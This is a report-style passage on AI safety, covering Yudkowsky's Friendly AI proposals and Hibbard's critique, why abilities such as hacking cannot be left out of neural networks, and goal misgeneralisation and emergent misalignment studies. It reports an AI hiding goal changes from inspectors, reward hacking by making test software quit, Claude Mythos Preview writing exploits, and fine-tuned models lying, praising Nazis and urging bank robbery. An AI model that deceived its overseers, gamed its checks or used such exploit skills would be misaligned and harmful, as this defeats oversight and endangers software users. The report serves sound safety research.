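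He gave a worked example of how an AI might learn from a programmer's statement, using the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI starts out only 10 per cent confident of it. Out of 100,000 imaginable worlds, the claim is true in 10,000, and the programmer asserts it in 9,000 of those. It is false in the other 90,000, and the programmer mistakenly asserts it in only 9. When the AI hears the programmer make the claim, 9,009 worlds remain possible, and its confidence rises to

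9,000 / 9,009 ≈ 99.9 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the AI's trust in the programmer. Under Yudkowsky's numbers, the programmer asserts a false claim once in ten thousand times. If the AI put the figure at one in ten, the programmer would also assert the claim in 9,000 of the worlds where it is false, and the AI's confidence would rise only to 50 per cent. The same applies to corrections of the AI's goals. An AI that is very sure of its goals, or doubts the people correcting it, can carry on much as before after a correction.

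An AI that accepts corrections can still do serious damage if they arrive too late. In one of Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. It agrees to revise its goals when he objects, but by then it has already transformed the American Midwest. In the next version, the AI asks first because it reasons that asking would take about ten seconds, while a mistake could obliterate a region.

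### A flight recorder

Yudkowsky also considered what to do if the goal system failed. A sufficiently intelligent AI whose goals had changed would probably hide the change, so an inspector looking at its current state might see nothing wrong.

His remedy was a complete record of the AI's history. If the hardware always responds the same way to the same inputs, and a recorder stores every input with its exact timing, engineers can rerun the system and reconstruct its state at any past moment. They could then search for the moment, however brief, when the AI first decided to hide something. They could also repeat the search years later with better tools, so the AI would have to hide its intentions from future methods too.

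Checking the whole record would take as much computing as the AI had used in its lifetime, and people would have to build the inspection tools without the AI's help. Yudkowsky thought that only very well-funded projects could afford this, and he did not expect the Institute to be one of them at the start. He described a less demanding version in which part of the AI would write readable summaries of its thoughts to a log that nobody could alter. The log would help only if the intention to hide appeared in the summaries, a person could recognise it, and the AI recorded it before acting on it.

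In this report's terms, the recorder is add-on safety because it detects a dangerous change without preventing it. It would also be less useful for a neural network than for the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. The record would include every weight and intermediate number, but engineers would have to work out which numbers amounted to a decision to deceive them.

### Checking a blueprint and checking a mind

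Yudkowsky compared his rules with Foresight's when he discussed whether governments should enforce them. The Foresight Guidelines ask for an encrypted blueprint that any copying error would randomise, and he thought it relatively easy to verify that a device has one. He thought verifying that an AI project used external reference semantics would be harder but possible. He saw no way to verify some of the other conditions. One was "unity of will", meaning that the programmers and the AI share a purpose and build safeguards together. Another was that the programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons when they told the AI what to value.

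He doubted that outward features reveal much about an AI. Many developers advertised their programs as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain, when the programs could barely have matched an earthworm's. He compared a law on Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that can be understood separately. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do this anyway. Others can write code that looks modular but isn't, and a court would struggle to tell the difference. He did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could also check was being followed.

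The contrast makes replicators look slightly better than they are, since encryption doesn't stop the prion-like defects that Yudkowsky worried about. But the inspector knows how encryption prevents most mutations from working, and can estimate how many get through. With an AI, an inspector might confirm that every recommended feature is present and still have little idea what the AI would do.

The single top goal seems to pass the first two of the four tests, because the programmers choose it in advance and can explain how it prevents harm. Whether an inspector could find it depends on whether the program has an identifiable goal system. Unlike the absence of a storage tank in a chemical plant, the goal would stay in place only if the AI chose to keep it when rewriting itself, so Yudkowsky wanted features that the AI would restore if someone deleted them.

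### Why blind search worried him

Yudkowsky's design assumed that programmers would build the AI's mind deliberately. The main alternative he considered was an evolutionary algorithm, which he described as design and testing with no intelligence in the design.

He imagined breeding an AI by its results at chess. Whatever goals it started with, only the parts that helped it win would survive. If the original AI wanted to win for the sake of some larger purpose, mutation would eventually remove that purpose, because it added nothing to the AI's score, and leave only a drive to win. The AI wouldn't necessarily develop an instinct for self-preservation. It would learn to protect its pawns, because it could lose those, but nothing in a chess game would threaten its memory.

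Yudkowsky thought that undirected evolution, given perhaps 10^25 operations per second, might produce a superintelligence, though probably not a Friendly one. He could think of no acceptable safeguard for it and suggested trying it only if grey goo was already consuming the Earth. He was less hostile to directed evolution, in which an intelligent designer proposes the changes, shields the goal system from mutation and tests for Friendliness as well as performance. He thought this might work, although it would be less safe than careful self-modification.

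Yudkowsky also doubted that evolution was an efficient use of computing. Suppose a mature AI has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 to test each change to itself. It can use 990 units to devise one good change, devise ten changes with 90 units each, or test a hundred random changes. Random changes may suit a small sorting routine, which is quick to test. For larger parts, he expected deliberate design to work better.

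### More computing, less understanding

Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because researchers can use brute force to make up for what they don't understand. He saw no reason why it should make Friendliness easier. The skill needed to build an AI would therefore fall over time, until it was well below the skill needed to build a safe one. He wrote that someone with a computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain might even create an AI by accident.

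At first, careful developers would be at only a small disadvantage. Yudkowsky expected the work on Friendliness to take less than a tenth as much effort as the rest of the AI. If the rest takes 100 years of programmers' time and Friendliness takes 10, a project that skips Friendliness saves about 9 per cent of the total. But if powerful computers reduce the rest to 5 years, skipping Friendliness saves two-thirds. Yudkowsky warned that a project that "cheated" in that situation would finish ahead of the others.

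He thought humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred. If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that none cheated would be about 60 per cent with ten projects and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred. He concluded that developers should create Friendly AI soon after AI first became feasible, before abundant computing greatly increased the rewards for carelessness.

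Much of this fits deep learning well. Developers now run a fairly simple procedure on enormous amounts of computing power and get abilities that nobody specified. The chess example also carries over in part, because training directly rewards only what the loss or reward measures.

But gradient descent works differently from evolution. Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that help, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every weight at once, and it usually adjusts one network instead of breeding a population. A language model also learns from an immense amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and why, while a chess tournament contains nothing about human values for an AI to keep. Yudkowsky's conclusion that blind search would almost certainly fail to preserve Friendliness therefore doesn't automatically apply to a trained model. Applying it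 would require a separate argument about what gradient descent tends to produce.

He also backed the wrong kind of project. He told readers that his theory of intelligence was neither "classical AI" nor "neural networks", and he expected a project with a fully worked-out theory to beat an evolutionary one with the same computing power. He added that all else is rarely equal, and that evolutionary projects might attract ten times the money. Large budgets did help a search-based approach win, but it searched by gradient descent rather than evolution.

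### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that Yudkowsky had misjudged both the technology and the politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that intelligence has to rest on learning, and that Yudkowsky's model of reasoning from probabilities was not enough to produce it. He expected the most dangerous AIs to get their values through reinforcement learning, and to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by companies and governments instead of five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks. He thought the owners would choose values that served profit or power.

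Hibbard argued that the Guidelines would do little to stop them because key terms were undefined. The AI was supposed to learn from its programmers' intentions and correct "mistaken" goals, but the Guidelines gave no rigorous standard for what counted as either, so an owner could interpret the words however it liked. Hibbard wanted a public movement to press for regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, as governments already do for cars and household chemicals.

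Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He admitted that the theory was incomplete and that its missing definitions were alarming, but he still held that reinforcement learning follows from reasoning about probabilities, not the other way round. He also disagreed that selfish owners were the main danger. He argued that anyone who tried to give an AI narrow or greedy values would not understand AI well enough to make it hold any values reliably, and was more likely to destroy the world by accident than to take it over. He considered large computers dangerous because they might let people "brute-force AI with no real understanding of it".

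Yudkowsky then conceded that he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. This undermined the comparison with Foresight, because a nanotechnologist can follow the vitamin rule without being able to invent it. If he was right, nobody could use the Guidelines on Friendly AI that way, and they would be useful mainly for teaching.

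Hibbard correctly expected that wealthy companies would own the largest AI systems and that those systems would get their behaviour from learning. Yudkowsky was right that developers could build powerful AI without understanding how it works inside. His strongest point against regulation was that officials could not tell from an AI's design whether its values were safe. But his reply assumed a single AI that improves itself very rapidly, and the case for leaving matters to the best researchers is weaker if AI advances gradually across many companies.

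In 2001, Hibbard proposed that AI should learn to recognise human happiness and treat it as a reward. Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained on pictures of smiling faces might learn the wrong lesson and fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. He described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them and does not require a particular algorithm. Yudkowsky insisted that the problem applied to learning from examples and rewards in general. Hibbard replied in another message that year that Yudkowsky had shown the problem only for primitive systems.

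By then Yudkowsky had revised his account of what the AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he presented the new version as an update to the part of the theory that defined Friendliness. In his *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard acknowledged that it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but complained that it still neglected politics.

### From crafted to grown

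In 2001 Yudkowsky treated an understandable AI as something that a competent project would build. In their 2014 chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented transparency as a matter of choosing between kinds of algorithm. They imagined a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program isn't given the applicants' race, yet it turns down black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, an auditor might discover that the recommendations are based partly on addresses in poor districts.

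This resembles Varshney's advice to use models that people can interpret, and it may still be good advice for mortgages. For general-purpose AI, developers adopted neural networks as the standard method because they worked far better, although Yudkowsky had once expected them to lose out to other methods. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), wrote that modern AI is grown rather than crafted. They argued that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not how the resulting numbers produce the AI's behaviour.

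Their description is broadly accurate for the network, although people still craft the system around it. It is harder to say how much danger follows from this. *Creating Friendly AI* relied on programmers being able to find and shape the AI's goals, which nobody can do directly with a set of weights. But a system can turn out well even if nobody specified its internals. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that people form their values through a process that is not that complicated and does not rely on principles very different from those behind deep learning. If so, developers might teach a network acceptable values through training, even though no inspector could confirm the result the way one can confirm that a blueprint is encrypted.

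## Why can a dangerous ability not simply be left out of a neural network?

The engineers at the phosgene plant could leave out the storage tank because it was a separate item on their drawings. A neural network's design specifies layers, units and connections, none of which has a particular function until training gives it one. A developer who doesn't want a network to be able to break into computers therefore can't prevent it by removing a part from the design.

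### The same layout with different skills

The one-weight network y = wx learned to triple its input because its training example paired 2 with 6. If the example had paired 2 with 10, it would have learned to multiply by five. Likewise, a developer can train the same large network layout on French novels, computer programs or protein sequences, and the resulting networks will have different skills even though their diagrams are identical.

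Before deep learning, computer vision relied on features that people designed by hand, according to the National Academies. A feature is a property of the input that a program responds to, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Engineers could read the list of features and remove some of them. Deep networks learn their own features from data, and they cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, from 26 per cent to under 3. Few developers would give up that accuracy to return to a list of features they could edit.

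The layout doesn't show how far a skill extends, either. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the course changed a little, human champions easily outflew it. An inspector with a complete diagram of the drone's network could not have predicted either result. Similarly, networks trained on scans from one type of MRI machine lose accuracy on scans from another.

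### One objective for every skill

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so any skill that raises p lowers the loss.

Suppose the training text includes "17 × 24 = 408", and 408 is a single token. A model that has learned to predict a three-digit number here but can't multiply might give all 900 of them equal probability, for a loss of ln 900, or about 6.8. A model that can multiply might give 408 a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Gradient descent therefore favours the ability to multiply, even though nobody specified it.

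Training a language model to predict text favours any skill that improves its predictions, whether the text is a chess commentary, a chemistry textbook or an account of how burglars defeat a lock. The loss function has no term for whether anyone wants the skill. Developers can filter some dangerous material out of the training data, but the remaining text still favours general skills, such as following an argument or working out what a program does. A model may be able to use these skills to reconstruct some of what the developers removed.

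### The same knowledge for attack and defence

Harmful skills are harder to leave out when they overlap with useful ones, as they often do in medicine. Someone designing a vaccine and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous both need to know how the virus enters cells and how the immune system recognises it.

Computer security provides an example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be very good at finding flaws in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. A video frame can consist of several slices. FFmpeg keeps a table recording which slice owns each part of the frame, and it writes 65,535 wherever no slice does. But it doesn't limit the number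 of slices. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice, writes data where it shouldn't, and crashes.

Anyone who understands this flaw can fix the program, for instance by rejecting frames with that many slices, and can also crash it. A model that could fix the program but not crash it would have to understand the flaw without being able to describe a video that triggers it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, so the ability to find such flaws is valuable to defenders.

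Defensive and offensive skills overlap only partly. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw, are different skills. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. But Anthropic had not designed it that way, and the gap largely closed with the next model, Mythos Preview.

Exploits are also useful to defenders. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so without this skill the model would leave its users with more reports to check by hand.

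### More features than neurons

Even if a harmful skill had nothing in common with useful ones, it might use the same neurons (the units of a network). A network can store more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across several of them. Researchers call this superposition.

Three features can fit into two neurons. Let feature A be the pattern (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87), where the numbers are the activity of the first and second neuron. Drawn as arrows, the patterns have equal length and point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero.

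| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present. When A and B occur together, both are read at half strength. This error doesn't matter much if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide in only about three inputs in 10,000. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that the networks packed in extra features this way when the features were rare enough.

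Suppose that B is a dangerous feature and an engineer tries to remove it by switching off a neuron. Switching off the first neuron erases A and leaves B at three-quarters strength. Switching off the second leaves A intact but makes B and C impossible to tell apart. B is spread across both neurons, so switching off either one cannot remove B alone.

The engineer could instead subtract B's pattern from the activity of both neurons. This would eliminate B but also weaken A and C to three-quarters strength. The damage can be much smaller in a real network, because thousands of neurons can represent a huge number of patterns that barely overlap. But the engineer would still have to know which pattern to subtract, and an ability such as hacking presumably involves a great many patterns. Networks also often have several components that do the same job, so if the engineer disables one, another may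 take over.

### What researchers can find inside

Interpretability researchers try to recover these patterns. In one common method, they train a second network to represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. They then look at what kinds of text activate each feature and name it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to trace individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, as expected. This is good evidence that the features did what their names suggest.

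But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it explains only one answer at a time. Certifying that a model can't hack would be much harder than finding a feature, because an inspector would have to show that no collection of features, including those the dictionary missed, could produce that ability on any prompt. When Anthropic wanted to know in 2026 how well Mythos Preview could hack, Carlini and colleagues gave it tasks and counted its successes.

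### Forecasting the average

A developer who cannot leave an ability out might at least hope to know when it will arrive. One quantity is fairly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's average loss falls smoothly as it gets larger, provided that data and computing power are not the bottleneck. If N is the number of weights, loss is roughly proportional to

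N^(−0.076).

Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a reduction of 16 per cent. Similar formulas hold for data and computing power. Developers use these formulas to plan training runs that cost millions of dollars. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

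The average loss is a poor guide to any one skill. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication problem. Learning to multiply reduces the loss on those tokens from 6.8 to 0.1, but it reduces the average loss by only 0.0000067, which nobody would notice if the average is around 2. A dangerous skill might matter on an equally small share of the training text, so even a perfect forecast of the average loss would not reveal whether the next model will have it.

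OpenAI had some success predicting particular skills. It used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems. But on another test, in which models judge whether a past decision was wise given what people knew at the time, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities arrived like this, developers would get no warning from smaller models.

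Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. More than 92 per cent of the apparent cases in a large collection of tests involved two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right, and the other only if the model put the most probability on the correct option. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the same models' scores rose gradually with size. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress.

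For example, suppose a model attempts a computer attack with 32 steps. It completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack. The chance of completing the attack is then p^32.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A tester who records only completed attacks will hardly notice when the model's success rate on each step rises from 80 to 90 per cent. When that rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the model goes from failing almost every attack to usually succeeding. A tester who counted successful steps would have seen steady progress throughout.

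Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a score can jump without a jump in the underlying skill. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because the harm itself can be all or nothing. An intruder who completes 31 steps and fails at the last one has not stolen the data. A gradual measure also gives warning only if somebody chose the right skill to measure beforehand, and a smooth curve is much easier to find once everyone knows which ability to look for.

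### Did anyone train Claude Mythos Preview to hack?

Carlini and colleagues wrote about Mythos Preview's cyber skills, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

The word "explicitly" matters because Anthropic did set out to make the model better at programming, and writing exploits is a kind of programming. The training data almost certainly also included public descriptions of past attacks. Outsiders cannot check exactly what the training rewarded, so they have to take Anthropic's word for the statement. Still, it is what one would expect from a procedure that strengthens any skill that helps, and Anthropic had little reason to build a hacking model deliberately and then withhold it from general release.

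Carlini and colleagues asked models to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had complete exploits the next morning.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack called The Last Ones. A model starts on a company's network and has to take it over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as stealing data from a protected database and groups the steps into nine milestones for scoring. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview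 completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The improvement looks smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

The p^32 formula fits these results only roughly. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps should complete about one attack in five, but Opus 4.6 completed none in ten attempts. That could easily be bad luck, since a model with a one-in-five chance would fail all ten attempts about 10% of the time. It could also mean that a few steps are much harder than the rest, in which case a model might stay stuck for a long time and then advance quickly once it could do them.

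AISI's simulation was easier than many real attacks because the simulated company network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. It combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and judged Mythos Preview clearly better at writing exploits. The improvement in finding flaws was less certain. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they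 were also spending much more to find them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic had no way of leaving the ability out, so it restricted who could use it. It initially gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and organisations so that they could repair important software. By October 2026, it was offering its most capable models to approved security professionals through three tiers of access and blocking fewer of their cyber requests. Chemical engineers would call this add-on safety, because the hazardous ability is still in the weights.

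### Ahead of the trend

AISI's experience also bears on the dispute over emergence, because AISI was already using a gradual measure before Mythos Preview arrived. Its researchers estimated how long a human expert would take to do each of a set of security tasks, then worked out the length of task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 they revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies that the length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and the second about 5.9-fold.

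According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's own index, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months.

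These figures are rough. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so AISI could not measure its limits. The figures also depend on how many tokens a model may use. AISI allowed 2.5 million per task to keep its comparisons fair. Without that cap, success rates were too high to calculate a task length. In the simulated network attack, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving at that limit. A model that is harmless under a low token limit can therefore be dangerous under a higher one, even though its weights are the same.

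Even versions of a model with the same name can differ in what they can do. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck.

Researchers can now anticipate many abilities by measuring partial progress, but they cannot reliably predict when an ability will become dangerous. Better forecasts would help developers prepare safeguards, but developers still would not know which weights to leave out.

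### Don't designed systems surprise people too?

Large designed systems also behave in ways nobody planned. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some are so complex and so tightly coupled that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

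Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, stressed in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, which made the sensors signal a touchdown. The software would then have responded as designed and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

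The contrast between designed and trained systems is partly a matter of degree. Both have more possible interactions than anyone can test, and in both, people may understand each small operation without foreseeing what the whole system will do. These problems are greater in neural networks than in most machines.

Inherent safety works in a complex plant because engineers can remove the hazard itself. If the plant has no phosgene tank, nobody needs to foresee every combination of faults that could empty one. Perrow reached a similar conclusion about some whole technologies, and recommended abandoning nuclear power because he thought its accidents were unavoidable and potentially catastrophic. A developer can likewise decline to build a powerful general-purpose neural network, but can't build one and leave out the ability to hack the way an engineer leaves out a tank.

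Investigators could trace the lander's failure to a sensor, a signal and a rule in the software because people had given each of them a job. Nobody gave the parts of a neural network such jobs, so investigators can't trace its failures in the same way. Its unplanned abilities also aren't malfunctions. The valve at Three Mile Island failed to do its job, whereas Mythos Preview wrote exploits because it was good at programming. Making a plant's parts more reliable should reduce accidents, but making a model more competent may strengthen its unwanted abilities.

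Designed software can have unplanned abilities too. One of Mythos Preview's exploits gave the attacker full control of FreeBSD, an operating system, by stringing together 20 fragments of code already present in it, each harmless in its proper place. The programmers had unknowingly supplied the fragments, but the skill of assembling them came from the attacker. Once the programmers know about the flaw that lets an attacker in, they can correct it and leave the rest of the system alone.

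The National Academies conclude that bringing machine learning up to the standards of safety engineering will require changes in research, training and engineering practice. The gap between designed and trained systems may partly close. Nobody specifies the parts of a trained network, but people may yet learn what those parts do, as biologists have with many bacterial genes. So far, interpretability researchers can do this for a few features on a few prompts. They are still far from being able to remove an ability that draws on much of what makes the model useful.

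## Why does the developer not set a trained model's goals directly?

A developer who cannot build a model without the ability to hack might try to ensure that it never sets out to hack. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan was to write one top goal into the program, but a neural network has no line of code where a goal could go. The developer writes only a training objective, such as a loss function or a rule for awarding points.

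The objective, the behaviour that scores well, and what the model comes to pursue can all differ. Suppose a developer awards a point whenever the model writes a program that passes a set of tests. A correct program earns the point, but so does one that makes the testing software quit before running any tests. Even a model that wrote only correct programs in training might have learned to aim for writing correct programs, passing tests, or satisfying whoever is checking. These aims earn the same points while the tests are sound, but they lead to different behaviour when a test is broken or nobody is checking.

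### Different networks with the same score

A small change to the one-weight network y = wx shows how training can leave the outcome open. Give it a second input, so that

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

In every training example, both inputs are 2 and the right answer is 6, so any two weights that add up to 3 give zero error. Because the inputs are equal, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, which preserves the difference between them. If both weights start at 0, they end at 1.5 and 1.5. If they start at 0 and 1, they end at 1 and 2.

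The two networks give identical answers on the training data, so no test drawn from that data could distinguish them. But if the first input is 2 and the second is 0, one network outputs 3 and the other outputs 2. The objective didn't cover that case, so the starting weights determined each network's answer. In a large network, the layout, the training procedure and any earlier training also affect which solution gradient descent reaches.

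### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

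This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its reward was for. The reward function contained no mistake for a developer to find. But in training, running right earned as much reward as seeking the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that always runs to the right will also hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the trained agent's small advantage may reflect only its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A developer who saw only the score could easily have thought the agent was looking for coins and sometimes missing them.

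The training method used one network to choose moves and another to estimate how much reward to expect. The estimating network gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The two networks had learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward.

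In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent find them anywhere. A maze game needed more variety, because the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the reward had appeared over a fairly large area. In both games, the researchers knew they had to separate the reward from its usual location. A developer of a general-purpose model would have to think of every such pair, or hope that varied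 training data separates them.

### Can anyone predict what an agent will pursue?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

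The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were largely consistent, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back, correctly predicting the more frequent choice for about 90 per cent of pairs. After the second stage, agents often still sought what they had learned to seek in the first, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably.

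These agents generally followed shape more than colour. In the earlier work by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line. Someone who knew only one of these results would have guessed the other wrong. Brown and Young could predict their agents' behaviour fairly well from the training history because they had many similar agents to learn from. A company training its largest model has only a few earlier models to compare it with.

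### From insecure code to bad advice

Language models can also learn far more from a narrow task than the developer intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 Python programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

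According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The second comparison suggests that the change depended on the model supplying flawed code without telling the user, not just on the flaws themselves.

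OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly malicious, and matching sets of correct advice did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Wang and colleagues also cite another group's work in which a small model, with 14 billion weights, gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

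Those models had example answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer, yet it became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. A single score carries very little information, so the training probably strengthened something the model had already learned in pretraining.

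### A villain in the weights?

Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and found one that responds to speech by morally dubious characters, which they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones most likely to give such answers. Those characters also behave badly in other ways.

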